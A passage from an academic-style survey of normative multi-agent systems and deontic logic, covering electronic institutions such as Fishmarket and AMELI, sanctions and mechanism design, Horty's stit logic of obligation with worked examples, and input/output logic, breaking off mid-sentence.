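Pablo Noriega and others at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona took the fish auctions of Spanish harbours as a model for such a marketplace. In the town of Blanes, sellers register their catch, buyers register for the auction, an auctioneer sells the boxes of fish, and buyers and sellers settle their accounts in separate places. Everyone knows which activity they are in and what they may say there. The group built an electronic version called Fishmarket, in which software agents could act as buyers, sellers and staff. From this they developed the general idea of an electronic institution, which d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues describe in *Communicating Open Systems* as a computational analogue of conventional institutions.

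Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004), in *AMELI*, describe the parts of an electronic institution using a double auction, in which both buyers and sellers name prices:

- **Roles** are the parts that agents can play, such as buyer, seller or trade manager. Rules apply to roles, so designers need not know which agents will turn up.
- **Scenes** are conversations with a fixed protocol. A scene is a graph whose nodes are the stages of the conversation. Each arrow carries a type of message, or a time limit, that moves the scene to the next stage. An arrow can also have constraints, for example that a buyer may accept only the lowest offer.
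- **The performative structure** is the network that connects the scenes. It determines which roles can move from one scene to another, and whether agents join an existing copy of a scene or start a new one. In the example, traders first go to a meeting room, where a trade manager matches them by the goods they want, and then to a trading room, where they become buyers or sellers.
- **Norms** create obligations across scenes. If an agent has said certain things in certain scenes, it ought to say something else, perhaps in a different scene.

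All actions in the institution are messages, which makes regimentation much easier. A designer draws the roles, scenes and network in a graphical editor called ISLANDER, which saves the specification as a file. A program called AMELI can run any ISLANDER specification, so changing the rules of the market only requires loading a new file.

AMELI is itself made up of agents. An institution manager admits newcomers, each scene has a scene manager, and each connection between scenes has a transition manager. Each outside agent gets a governor, a program that passes on its messages, and can communicate only with that governor. The outside agent can be written in any programming language and have any design, as long as it can open a communication channel. This arrangement matters in an open system, where agents come from different owners and may be faulty or fraudulent.

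In one test run, a buyer called BIGWire tried to submit a demand for 0 units at 18 euros. The path of the bid shows how the parts work together:

1. BIGWire asks its governor to submit the demand in the trading room.
2. The governor forwards the request to the scene manager, which knows the protocol and the current stage of the conversation.
3. The scene manager looks for an arrow from this stage that matches the message and checks the constraints on it. A demand for 0 units violates one of them, so the scene manager rejects it. The governor tells BIGWire that the action has failed, and the other traders never receive the message.

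Now suppose that BIGWire tries again with 10 units:

4. The scene manager accepts the demand, records the quantity and price, and moves the scene to its next stage. It sends the message to the governors of the agents concerned, which deliver it.
5. When all bids and offers are in, BIGWire accepts the lowest offer. This message takes the same route.
6. The acceptance triggers a norm in BIGWire's governor, which adds an obligation to pay to its list and informs BIGWire. It also adds a temporary rule that will delete the obligation once BIGWire has paid.

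The institution regiments the bid but not the payment, and it cannot record that the payment is missing. AMELI's operations for norms add obligations and remove fulfilled ones, but Esteva and colleagues describe none that records a violation. The obligation specifies an agent, a message and a scene but no deadline, so BIGWire can owe the money indefinitely.

*A Distributed Architecture for Norm-Aware Agent Societies*, by García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, gives the example of a buyer who accepts a car for 1,200. The buyer must then pay that sum and may not ask to leave the payment scene. The system records attempted messages separately from valid ones, so the designer can choose whether to discard an illegal message, punish the attempt, or do both.

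*Distributed norm management for multi-agent systems* (Vasconcelos, García-Camino and colleagues, 2011) gives obligations a deadline, as Nomad does, and counts an unsent message as a violation only once the deadline has come. It therefore doesn't confuse "late" with "not yet", as the ODRL queries do. The rules of procedure remain regimented, but agents can break the norms about what they owe each other. The system spreads the records of obligations over the activities of a marketplace, from registration and negotiation to payment and delivery. If there were only one central record, all trade would stop when it became unavailable.

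### Power without permission

AMELI records a purchase when BIGWire sends a certain message. This string of characters counts as a purchase because of a constitutive norm, a rule by which one thing counts as another within an institution. The philosopher John Searle popularized the idea with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". Noriega and colleagues use it to connect three levels: events in the physical world, their representation in a computer, and institutional facts such as ownership. For example, handing over a box of fish counts as a sale only if the setting is suitable and the seller owns the fish.

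Constitutive norms give certain people institutional power, the ability to bring about an institutional result by doing an act that counts as it. Power is different from permission. In a fish market, for example, the auctioneer's cry of "sold" may count as a sale, while the rules forbid the auctioneer to sell below the price set by the boat's owner. An auctioneer who sells below that price has the power to do so but not the permission. The buyer still owns the fish, but the auctioneer has violated a rule and may owe the boat's owner the difference. A visitor might be permitted to shout "sold", since no rule forbids it, but has no power to sell the fish by doing so.

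The permission operator of standard deontic logic (SDL) can express that a sale is allowed, but not that the auctioneer's cry would bring one about.

The distinction also shows that AMELI's regimentation works largely by withholding power. AMELI can't prevent an agent on someone else's computer from sending a demand for 0 units, but it can refuse to count the message as a bid. A system that only sorts messages into valid and invalid ones cannot represent the auctioneer's forbidden sale, because rejecting the message prevents the sale and accepting it treats the sale as permitted. The designer needs a rule that both accepts the message and records the violation, which the separate records of García-Camino and colleagues make possible.

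Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti treated power as a basic concept alongside commitments, roles and norms. Their abstract in Boella and colleagues' 2009 collection describes a formal language for specifying artificial institutions. A program can apply automatic deduction to such a specification to simulate or monitor the institution.

### Sanctions for rational agents

If agents can break a norm, the designer has to consider whether they will want to. Tennenholtz (1998) defined a stable social law as one that makes deviation irrational. Its stability comes from the choice of permitted actions. In *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*, Bulling and Dastani add sanctions and draw on mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a desired result.

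Their norms have two parts. A counts-as rule identifies a violation, and a sanction rule attaches a consequence to it. For a car park, the rules would be:

- {car parked, not paid} ⇒ {parking violation}
- {parking violation} ⇒ {fine of 50 euros}

Each agent has a ranked list of descriptions of how events might unfold, written in temporal logic, with a number for each. The first description on the list that turns out to be true determines how well the agent has done. Consider a driver with this list:

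- 3 points: I park without paying and never get a fine.
- 2 points: I park and never get a fine.
- 1 point: I park.
- 0 points: anything else.

Without the sanction rule, the driver gets 3 points for not paying and 2 for paying, so not paying is rational. With the rule, not paying leads to a fine and only 1 point, so paying is rational. But a driver whose list begins with "I park without paying", with no mention of fines, gets the top score for not paying with or without the rule, and will ignore the sanction.

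With several agents, the best choice for one may depend on what the others do. Bulling and Dastani therefore use Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. The designer specifies the desired behaviour for each set of preferences the agents might have. A set of norms implements this behaviour if the agents behave as specified in every equilibrium of the resulting game. Norms that leave the game with no equilibrium trivially meet this definition.

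In Bulling and Dastani's worked example, two agents each show heads or tails, and the designer wants to avoid the state that results when they show different sides. With one set of preferences, both agents want that state, so without norms the only equilibria are the two combinations that lead to it. Bulling and Dastani then add a violation and a sanction that changes the state. In the new game, the agents can no longer choose those two combinations. The example therefore shows regimentation more than deterrence, although the formal rules are written as a sanction.

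The model also assumes that the system detects every violation. In a real car park with a fee of 5 euros, a fine of 50 makes paying the fee cheaper only if inspectors catch more than one in ten of those who don't pay. The model leaves out the cost of catching them.

The longer *Norm-based mechanism design* (2016) examines how hard it is to check whether given norms have the intended effect, and whether any such norms exist. For equilibria, these problems are at the second and third levels of the polynomial hierarchy, where NP-complete problems are at the first. They are at these higher levels because checking a set of norms involves considering every combination of strategies and, for each undesirable one, finding an agent that would gain by changing its strategy, while designing norms adds a search for a set that passes this test.

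### Tests and working systems

Fishmarket's best-documented trial was a tournament, reported by Béjar and Rodríguez-Aguilar, in which undergraduates at the Technical University of Catalonia entered sixteen buyer agents as coursework. The agents competed in groups of four over three knockout rounds, bidding for boxes of fish in auctions where the price falls until a buyer accepts. The students decided what information their agents would use and how the agents would bid. The tournament tested bidding strategies within fixed rules, but it provided little evidence about what happens when agents try to break the rules, which was the reason for having governors.

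The published run of AMELI was smaller still, with a trade manager, two buyers and two sellers in the completed trading scene. The run showed that the software could run a specification and reject an invalid message. Esteva and colleagues state that AMELI can run across several machines to handle large numbers of agents, but they give no measurements. The Barcelona group also designed MASFIT, a system to connect buyer agents with real auction houses, which would have brought the idea back to the fish trade.

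Noriega and colleagues, who include one of the originators of electronic institutions, concede that "there are not many examples of actual regulated MAS applications". They explain that the idea was recent and that few approaches to multi-agent systems dealt with norms explicitly, and they acknowledge that the normative part of some existing systems may be "flimsy". Their candidates include simulators for water policy, virtual worlds and a platform for innovation projects, as well as eBay and PayPal, which had far more users than anything the field had built. The owners of such markets set most of the rules when they design the system and enforce them through fixed procedures, which is a form of regimentation. They use sanctions to enforce some of the other rules, and they need no explicit language of norms for either.

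## Stit logic and utilitarian deontic logic

ATL, which Galimullin and Kuijer used to write conditions into social laws, can express that a group of agents has a strategy for reaching a goal, but not that the group is following it. Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008) point out in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency* that stit logic can express both. "Stit" is short for "sees to it that". In 1988 the philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff proposed "agent α sees to it that A" as a standard form for statements about what somebody does. Unlike dynamic logic, stit logic does not name actions. Broersen and colleagues describe it as identifying an action by the agent who performs it and the effect it achieves.

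The main work on obligation in this tradition is *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), by the American philosopher John Horty. Horty asks whether "Ann ought to lock the door", an ought-to-do, means the same as "it ought to be that Ann locks the door", an ought-to-be. He argues that it does not, mainly through an example of a five-dollar bet.

### Moments, histories and choices

Stit logic assumes that the future is open. A moment is a state of the whole world at an instant, and moments form a tree that branches only towards the future. A history is one complete path through the tree. At closing time, whether the front door will be locked tonight may depend on which history unfolds, so the logic evaluates statements at a moment and a history together. A statement A is settled at a moment, written □A, if it is true on every history through that moment, and possible, written ◇A, if it is true on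 at least one.

An agent's choice narrows the future without fully determining it. Formally, each agent's choices at a moment divide the histories through that moment into groups that do not overlap (a partition). Suppose Ann and Ben are closing a shop. Ann can lock the front door or leave it open, and Ben has the same choice at the back door.

```
     h1     h2          h3     h4
       \    /             \    /
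    +----------+       +----------+
    |   lock   |       |  leave   |     Ann's choices
    +----------+       +----------+
              \         /
               \       /
                   m                    closing time
```

Ben's choices divide the same four histories differently. He locks the back door on h1 and h3 and leaves it open on h2 and h4.

The remaining condition is independence of agents. If we pick any one choice for each agent, at least one history must belong to all the choices picked. Here there are four combinations with one history each. Ann's choice therefore cannot remove any of Ben's options at the same moment, though it can affect his later options. Also, if Ann can guarantee that the radio is on, Ben cannot guarantee at that moment that it is off, since there would then be a history in which it was both on and off.

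The simplest stit operator is the Chellas stit, which Horty and Belnap named after Brian Chellas, although his own version lacked independence. The deliberative stit adds a second condition. Horty and Belnap used this operator in *The deliberative stit* (1995) to study omission and ability as well as action.

- **Chellas stit:** [α]A is true at a moment on a history h if A is true on every history in the group that α chooses on h.
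- **Deliberative stit:** α deliberatively sees to it that A if [α]A is true and A is not settled.

| | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F: the front door is locked tonight | true | true | false | false |
| S: both doors are locked tonight | true | false | false | false |
| D: it gets dark tonight | true | true | true | true |
| Ann sees to it that F (either operator) | true | true | false | false |
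| Ann sees to it that S (either operator) | false | false | false | false |
| Ann sees to it that D (Chellas) | true | true | true | true |
| Ann sees to it that D (deliberative) | false | false | false | false |

Ann does not see to it that both doors are locked, even on h1, because her choice also allows h2. On h1, Ann and Ben see to it as a group, because h1 is the only history that both their choices allow. On h3 and h4, Ann sees to it that the front door is not locked, so leaving it unlocked counts as something she does. The logic also distinguishes possibility from ability, since S is possible (◇S) but Ann has no choice that would guarantee it (◇[Ann]S is false).

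The Chellas stit counts Ann as responsible for nightfall, and the deliberative stit corrects this by requiring that she have a real alternative. In a review of Horty's book, Paul McNamara calls this requirement contentious. Suppose the lock on the front door has jammed shut and Ann, who doesn't know this, decides to keep it locked. She has arguably made a deliberate choice because she believed she had an alternative, but under the deliberative stit she did not see to anything.

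Another of McNamara's objections applies to both operators. Someone shoots a person, and a gust of wind could have knocked the bullet off course but didn't. The bullet misses on some history compatible with the shooter's choice, so under either operator the shooter did not see to it that the victim was hit. McNamara writes that this "smacks of getting away with murder". A software designer can avoid the result by leaving the gust out of the model, but then what an agent counts as having done depends on which accidents the designer thinks are worth modelling.

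### The older analysis and the five-dollar bet

To introduce obligation, Horty gives each history a number for how good it is. OA, "it ought to be that A", is true at a moment if A is true on the best histories through it. This is SDL with the best histories as the ideal alternatives, assuming that there are best ones. The traditional analysis of "α ought to see to it that A" is then:

- O[α]A: it ought to be that α sees to it that A.

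Philosophers call this the Meinong–Chisholm reduction, after Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm, whose paradox is a problem for SDL. It handles some cases well. In an example from *Session 10*, a set of course notes from Ruhr University Bochum, Albert competes for a medal he cannot be sure of winning. The best history is one on which Albert wins, so it ought to be that he wins. But he can guarantee only a good performance, so it ought to be that he sees to it that he performs well, but not that he sees to it that he wins.

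The philosopher Peter Geach objected that the reduction does not identify who has the duty. Fred dances with Ginger exactly when Ginger dances with Fred. If it ought to be that one of these happens, it ought to be that the other does, so Fred would have a duty to dance with Ginger whenever she had a duty to dance with him. Horty replies that "Fred sees to it that they dance" can be true when "Ginger sees to it that they dance" is not, and vice versa. McNamara finds the reply odd, because neither partner can guarantee that the other will dance. In the model Horty uses for the reply, neither Fred nor Ginger can refuse.

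Horty rejects the reduction for a different reason. In his example, an agent has five dollars and can bet or keep them. Winning doubles the money and losing leaves nothing. Let G stand for "the agent gambles".

| Choice | Histories | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | h1, h2 | 10, 0 |
| Keep the money | h3, h4 | 5, 5 |

On the best history, h1, the agent gambles and thereby sees to it that G. So O[α]G is true, which on the older analysis means that the agent ought to gamble. Nothing in the story supports this, since the agent can choose to gamble but not to win, and gambling may also lead to the worst outcome. Paul Bartha (2002), in a review also titled *Agency and Deontic Logic*, finds the example completely convincing and adds that the reduction gives the same answer whatever the odds are, so the agent would be obliged to bet even with a one-in-a-million chance of winning.

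Bartha objects that Horty's numbers are supposed to measure overall value, but the bookmaker loses whatever the agent wins. If the bookmaker's money counts equally, all four histories are equally good and the example fails. As an easy repair, Bartha suggests replacing the bet with a decision on whether to allow research that may bring everyone cheap energy or a nuclear disaster.

McNamara's objection is harder to answer. The gambling argument depends on the principle behind Ross's paradox, that whatever follows from an obligation is also obligatory. It ought to be that the agent wins, and nobody can win without gambling, so it ought to be that the agent gambles. Many deontic logicians reject this principle. If they are right, a defender could keep the reduction and replace Horty's O. But the same principle holds for Horty's own ought-to-do operator.

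### Ordering actions by dominance

Horty's replacement compares actions instead of histories. *Agency and obligation*, a 1996 paper by Horty, had already set it out, using an ordering from the theory of choice under uncertainty. An action is a set of histories, so one could call an action better if all its outcomes are at least as good as all the outcomes of the other. That test is often too strict. Suppose α packs parcels carefully or carelessly, while β decides how many parcels there are:

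| | β sends many | β sends few |
|---|---|---|
| α packs carefully | 10 | 4 |
| α packs carelessly | 8 | 2 |

Careful packing may lead to 4 and careless packing to 8, so the simple test finds neither better. But careful packing is better whatever β does. Horty therefore compares actions state by state, where a state for α is one combination of choices by all the other agents. Independence ensures that every action of α's is compatible with every state. The definitions are:

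- **Weak dominance:** action K′ weakly dominates K if, in every state, each history that K′ allows is at least as good as each history that K allows.
- **Strict dominance:** K′ strictly dominates K if K′ weakly dominates K and K does not weakly dominate K′.
- **Optimal:** an action is optimal if no available action strictly dominates it.
- **Obligatory:** ⊙[α]A, "α ought to see to it that A", is true if every optimal action guarantees A.

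An agent with infinitely many choices may have no optimal one. Horty's general definition covers this case by requiring that, for every action that does not guarantee A, some better action does, and so does every action better than that one.

In the parcel example, careful packing is the only optimal action, so α ought to see to it that the parcels are carefully packed. If α packs carelessly, ⊙[α]A is true and [α]A is false on the same history, so the logic can represent a violation.

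The bet involves no other agent, so there is only one state. Neither action weakly dominates the other, because keeping the money yields 5, while gambling can yield 10 or 0. Both actions are therefore optimal. Gambling guarantees G and keeping the money guarantees that G is false, so the agent has no duty to gamble or to refrain. If a croupier's choice decided who won, there would be two states, but neither action would be at least as good in both. If keeping the money were worth 10, it would dominate gambling, and the agent ought to keep it.

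Horty leaves probabilities out of the theory because they are often unavailable or meaningless, especially for other agents' choices. McNamara objects that the theory then yields far too few obligations. If I have promised to be somewhere and have to drive there, another driver could run a red light and kill me whatever I do on the road. Driving there therefore does not dominate staying at home, and the theory implies that I have no duty to go. McNamara grants that this verdict would be reasonable for someone who knew nothing about how other drivers behave. But people usually know more than that, even if they can't put numbers on it, and McNamara sees the failure to account for such knowledge as a problem for decision theory in general.

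The ordering is also technically odd in that, as McNamara notes, a risky action is not "at least as good" as itself, since one of its outcomes is worse than another. Such an action can still be optimal, because optimality only requires that no action strictly dominates it, but the oddity can hide real differences between actions. Suppose two actions lead to the same coin toss for 10 or 0 if β stays, and one of them leads to a better result if β leaves. Dominance reasoning should favour that one. By Horty's definition it does not dominate the other, because that would require a possible 0 to be at least as good as a possible 10 when β stays.

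Bartha mainly criticizes the use of a single scale of value for all agents. In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents each cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other nothing. If histories are valued by adding up the payoffs, cooperating gives 6 instead of 5 when the other agent cooperates and 5 instead of 2 when the other defects. Both agents therefore ought to cooperate, and the dilemma disappears. Bartha suggests letting values vary between agents. If each agent's own payoff is the measure, defecting dominates, which restores the conflict between individual and collective interest. Barteld Kooi and Allard Tamminga took a similar step in a 2008 paper on moral conflicts between groups, with a logic for what one group ought to do in the interest of another.

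### Two drivers on a narrow road

When an agent has no dominant choice, what it ought to have done may seem to depend on what others did. Horty's test case comes from earlier work on moral luck, the influence of outside factors on how we judge people. Two drivers, α and β, approach each other on a one-lane road, with no time to stop or communicate. Each either swerves or continues, and there is only one direction to swerve, so they avoid a collision only if exactly one of them swerves.

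| | β swerves | β continues |
|---|---|---|
| α swerves | collision, 0 | safe, 1 |
| α continues | safe, 1 | collision, 0 |

From the dominance perspective, both of α's actions are optimal, because each is better in one state and worse in the other. So α has no duty to swerve and no duty to continue. Horty contrasts this with an orthodox perspective, on which α ought to do whatever is best given what β in fact does. If β continues, α ought to swerve, and if β swerves, α ought to continue. Unlike the dominance ought, the orthodox ought therefore varies between histories at the same moment.

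Pigozzi and van der Torre report Horty's explanation that the orthodox ought is a judgment made looking back on the event, while the dominance ought is made looking forward. After a collision in which both drivers continued, α may say from a hospital bed, "I ought to have swerved," in the orthodox sense. In the dominance sense, the driver can regret the choice but is not to blame for it, because either choice could have led to a collision. McNamara thinks this distinction matches people's wavering about what is right in such cases, and may explain it.

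A program that has to choose can use only the dominance ought, because it does not know what β is doing. An auditor with a complete record can use the orthodox ought, but it still needs careful interpretation. After a crash in which both drivers continued, the orthodox ought implies that each driver ought to have swerved, even though they would also have crashed if both had swerved.

A group can also fail to do its best even when each member satisfies the orthodox ought. Suppose two colleagues can each go to the new office or the old one. Meeting at the new office is worth 10, meeting at the old one 6, and missing each other 0. If both go to the old office, each has done the best thing given what the other did, but together they should have gone to the new one. However, Bartha cites Horty's proof that if the group makes an optimal choice by the orthodox standard, so does every member.

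### Professor Procrastinate

What an agent ought to do now may also depend on what the same agent will do later. Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, discusses this issue through the debate between actualism and possibilism. In the standard example, from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, a journal invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. But if he accepts, he will keep putting the review off and never write it, although nothing prevents him from writing it.

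| | Writes the review | Does not write it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 10 | 0 |
| Declines | 4 | 5 |

If he declines, somebody less competent reviews the book, which is worth 5. Writing a review after declining wastes his time and is worth 4. According to possibilism, he ought to accept, because the best thing he can do is accept and then write the review. According to actualism, he ought to decline, because he would not in fact write the review if he accepted.

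Horty represents the case with strategies, plans that specify a choice at each moment the agent may reach. He evaluates a strategy within a field, the part of the tree that the agent takes into account. If the field includes the later choice about writing, "accept, then write" guarantees 10 and is the only optimal strategy. Procrastinate therefore ought to accept, which is the possibilist conclusion.

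To capture actualism, Horty narrows the field to the first choice. Accepting then has the possible values 10 and 0, and declining has 4 and 5. Neither dominates the other, so it is no longer true that the agent ought to accept. Actualism requires that he ought to decline, but that isn't true either. Narrowing the field treats him as gambling on his own later behaviour. As Pigozzi and van der Torre explain, this is wrong for the story, where we assume that he won't write the review.

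Removing the history on which he accepts and writes would make accepting worth 0, so declining would dominate it and he ought to decline. But the model would then imply that he can't write the review, and in the story he can. Branching time has no natural way to represent an action that an agent could take but wouldn't, since nothing at the first moment determines which later branch he would take. Horty acknowledged that a proper treatment of strategic oughts "might well push us beyond the borders of the current representational formalism".

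Procrastination also raises a simpler problem. Someone who ought to visit a relative may always intend to go next week without the visit ever becoming impossible. Pigozzi and van der Torre conclude that every obligation to act should have a deadline, as obligations do in Nomad and some electronic institutions.

### Axioms without utilities

Horty defined the dominance ought through models. To reason with it automatically, one also needs axioms or a procedure for finding proofs. In 2004 Yuko Murakami provided a set of axioms that is sound and complete, meaning that it proves exactly the formulas that are true in all of Horty's models. The stit part rests on earlier work by Ming Xu, which treats □ and each [α] as standard modal operators and adds □A → [α]A and an axiom for independence. For two agents, the independence axiom is:

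- (◇[α]A ∧ ◇[β]B) → ◇([α]A ∧ [β]B)

If α can guarantee A and β can guarantee B, then they can do both at once. The dominance ought needs the following further principles, in one common formulation:

- ⊙[α](A → B) → (⊙[α]A → ⊙[α]B). This is axiom K of SDL.
- □A → ⊙[α]A. Whatever is settled is obligatory, a relative of SDL's necessitation rule.
- ⊙[α]A → □⊙[α]A. An obligation does not depend on which history unfolds.
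- ⊙[α]A → ◇[α]A. "Ought" implies "can".
- □([α]A → [α]B) → (⊙[α]A → ⊙[α]B). If every choice that guarantees A also guarantees B, a duty to see to A brings a duty to see to B.

Axiom D follows. Also, α cannot have a duty to see to A while β has a duty to see to not-A, because α could then guarantee A and β could guarantee not-A, which independence rules out.

None of these principles mentions values or dominance. Van Berkel and Lyon (2019), in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic*, therefore drop the numerical values and show how to translate their models into utilitarian ones. The translation is simple at a single moment. If a model marks at least one of each agent's choices as right, we can give every history one point for each agent who makes a right choice on it. A right choice then scores one point more than a wrong one whatever the other agents do, so the optimal choices are exactly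 those marked as right. Van Berkel and Lyon also add time to the language, which makes it harder to assign values to whole histories. Bartha regretted that the book deals mainly with utilitarianism, but the axioms suit any ethical theory that leaves each agent at least one right choice.

Researchers in robot ethics later used Murakami's axioms. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) develops reasoning procedures for the same logic and some of its variants. Each procedure determines whether a given formula is valid and produces a certificate that others can check. A designer can use such a procedure to find out whether a set of duties for several agents implies a further duty.

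### What groups cost

Herzig and Schwarzentruber examined how much time such procedures take in stit logic without obligations. They considered satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula can be true in some model. A designer who checks whether a specification is consistent is solving this problem.

| Language | Difficulty of satisfiability |
|---|---|
| Stit for one agent | NP-complete |
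| Stit for two or more individual agents | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Stit for groups, with three or more agents | undecidable |

Even checking a proposed solution to a NEXPTIME-complete problem can take exponential time. No program can give the right answer in every case of an undecidable problem. Herzig and Schwarzentruber also proved that no finite list of axioms in the usual style can capture the group logic with three or more agents.

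The proof represents combinations of choices as points in a grid. With three agents, each point has three coordinates, one for each agent's choice. If agents 2 and 3 act as a group, they fix their own coordinates and leave agent 1's open. "Agents 2 and 3 see to it that A" therefore means that A is true along a whole line of the grid. The other two pairs of agents correspond to lines in the other two directions. Logicians already knew that a modal logic with one operator for each direction of a three-dimensional grid is undecidable, and Herzig and Schwarzentruber translated that logic into group stit.

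These results also apply to any logic that extends group stit, including one with Horty's group obligations. Murakami's axioms avoid the problem because they cover only individual agents. Limiting which groups the language can mention also avoids it. If each group contains the previous one, as in {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}, satisfiability is only NP-complete. A third option is to express only what groups can do, not what they actually do. ATL has a single operator for "group J has a strategy to make A true at the next step". Stit logic needs three operators to express this, as in "it is possible that J sees to it that A is true next". ATL's satisfiability problem is EXPTIME-complete, and therefore decidable.

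*A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) adapts stit models to programs by replacing the general tree with interpreted systems, a standard model of distributed computing in which each agent has a local state and time advances in steps.

### Knowing what one is doing

In Horty's theory, an agent's obligations depend on the facts, whether or not the agent knows them. This causes a problem in a variant of the bet. Ben puts a coin under a cup, and Ann doesn't see which side is up. She can bet on heads, bet on tails or keep five dollars. She gets ten dollars for a correct bet and nothing for a wrong one.

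The coin is already in place, so each bet has a settled result. Whether it shows heads or tails, the only optimal action is to bet on the side showing, so Ann ought to place that bet and therefore ought to gamble. Ann can follow this reasoning, so she knows that she ought to gamble, although she does not know which bet to place.

This is one of Horty's three puzzles about knowledge. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019) answers them with two operators. The objective ought is the one we have been using. The subjective ought compares Ann's options across every situation she cannot rule out and across the choices of other agents. Betting on heads gives 10 or 0, depending on the coin, and keeping the money gives 5 in both situations, so neither dominates and Ann has no subjective duty to gamble. In another of the puzzles, Ann can bet only on heads, and keeping the money brings her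 10. If the coin shows heads, both options are equally good, so she has no objective duty to refrain and therefore can't know that she has one. She does have a subjective duty to refrain, because refraining is as good as betting if the coin shows heads and better if it shows tails.

The subjective ought still does not settle the miners' puzzle that Cignarale solved with expected values. None of the three options dominates another, so the rescuers are permitted to block a shaft at random and risk all ten lives. Dominance can account for ignorance but not for how bad a gamble is.

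Whether someone who breaks a rule is to blame can also depend on what they knew. Most legal systems require a guilty mind, or *mens rea*, for serious crimes. Jan Broersen, a Dutch computer scientist, added knowledge to deontic stit logic in 2011 to distinguish knowing from unknowing violations. Suppose a nurse gives a patient a drug to which the patient is allergic. Let H stand for "the patient comes to harm" and K for "the nurse knows that". If the drug is certain to cause harm, [nurse]H is true. K[nurse]H is true only if her choice guarantees harm in every situation she cannot rule out. She violates a strict rule against harm whether or not she knows the drug will cause it, but she violates a rule against knowingly causing harm only if K[nurse]H is true. Broersen and colleagues explain that the status of an act can likewise depend on whether the agent performed it intentionally or deliberately.

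Broersen's 2011 logic defines obligation using violation constants like Anderson's V, which Bartha had brought into stit logic in 1993, rather than dominance. A violation constant can mark a later moment as one that follows a breach, which is useful for assigning responsibility. Dominance alone and Cignarale's expected values do not show whether a moment follows a breach.

Ramirez Abarca (2023), in *Logics of Responsibility*, adds intentions. A doctor may know that a treatment will make a patient's hair fall out but not intend this, so knowledge and intention need separate operators. The thesis combines logics of action, knowledge, obligation and intention into one system that can express several kinds of responsibility, and provides axioms for the logics it introduces. Broersen's paper at DEON 2025 in Vienna returns to responsibility for past events and reconsiders how to formalise it.

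At the same conference, Edward Roussel and Stef Frijters presented "Quantified Deontic STIT Logic", according to dblp's contents list for *17th DEON 2025* (2025). Quantifiers express "all" and "some" in logic. The logics described so far need a separate operator for each named agent, so a rule for all borrowers becomes a list of rules for Ann, Ben and everyone else, which the designer has to extend whenever somebody joins the library. With quantifiers, one formula can cover every borrower, much as the rules of an electronic institution apply to roles. Quantifiers can also distinguish two claims that people easily confuse after an accident. One is that somebody ought to call an ambulance, which may leave every bystander waiting for the others. The other is that a particular person has a duty to call.

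## Norms as rules: input/output logic and defeasible deontic logic

In stit logic, as in SDL, a formula such as "Ann ought to lock the door" is true or false at a point in a model. Many philosophers doubt that norms can be true or false. A library can adopt the rule "return books within three weeks", a borrower can break it and a critic can call it unfair, but it makes no sense to ask whether the rule is true. A conclusion follows from premises if it must be true whenever they are, so if norms have no truth value, no norm can follow from another. Yet someone who has to return all library books on time, and has borrowed this one, will conclude that this one has to go back on time. This conflict is called Jørgensen's dilemma, after the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen, who drew attention to it in the 1930s.

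Most deontic logicians continued their work despite this problem. Makinson and van der Torre (2007) complain in *What is Input/Output Logic?* that formal work often ignores the distinction between norms and statements, and freely negates norms or combines them with "and" and "or". David Makinson had returned to the problem in the 1999 volume from the Bologna workshop, and in 2000 he and Leendert van der Torre published input/output logic, a new kind of deontic logic.

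In input/output logic, a norm is a pair (a, x), where a is a condition and x is what the norm requires under that condition. Both a and x are ordinary statements, but the pair is not a formula, so it cannot be negated and is neither true nor false. A normative system, in the narrower sense, is a set of such pairs. Makinson and van der Torre call logic the "secretarial assistant" to this set because it only prepares the facts that go in and unpacks the obligations that come out. The results are statements about the rules, such as "under this library's rules, Ann now ought to return the book", which can be true or false.

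### Facts in, obligations out

The basic operation, simple-minded output, has three steps. Let G be the set of norms, A the set of facts, and Cn(A) everything that follows from A in ordinary logic.

1. Expand the facts to Cn(A).
2. Collect the requirement of every norm whose condition is in Cn(A).
3. Add everything that follows from those requirements.

The definition is out₁(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))). The facts do not pass into the output, which matters when somebody has broken a rule. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2025) gives the example of an unconditional norm against killing and a person who has killed. The output is the obligation not to kill. If we wrote the norm as an ordinary implication, it would contradict the fact, and every statement would follow.

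Two extensions make the operation stronger. Suppose a parcel office has three norms: a parcel with batteries ought to have a red label, a parcel with perfume ought to have a blue label, and a parcel with a red or blue label ought to have a declaration form. The table shows the output for a parcel that contains both batteries and perfume, and for one that contains batteries or perfume when the clerk doesn't know which.

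| Operation | Batteries and perfume | Batteries or perfume |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-minded | both labels | nothing |
| Basic | both labels | a red or blue label |
| Reusable | both labels, the form | nothing |
| Basic reusable | both labels, the form | a red or blue label, the form |

Basic output adds reasoning by cases, keeping what is obligatory in every complete description of the world that fits the facts. Reusable output puts each requirement back in as if it were a fact, so the duty to attach a label triggers the norm about labelled parcels.

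The reusable operations combine factual and deontic detachment. In the dyadic logics, this combination led to a conflict as soon as someone broke a rule.

### The cottage with a dog

Prakken and Sergot's cottage rules show the same thing happening here. As pairs, with ⊤ for a condition that always holds, they are:

- (⊤, no dog)
- (dog, sign)
- (no dog, no sign)

If there is a dog, simple-minded output applies the first two norms and gives "no dog" and "a sign". This output is consistent, but it has the pragmatic oddity of requiring both no dog and a sign about one. Reusable output feeds "no dog" back in as input, which triggers the third norm and gives "no sign". The output is now inconsistent, so it contains every statement. *Constrained I/O logics* (Parent and van der Torre, 2015) derives this explosion for Chisholm's own story, which has the same form.

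Makinson and van der Torre's solution, constrained output, looks for the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts:

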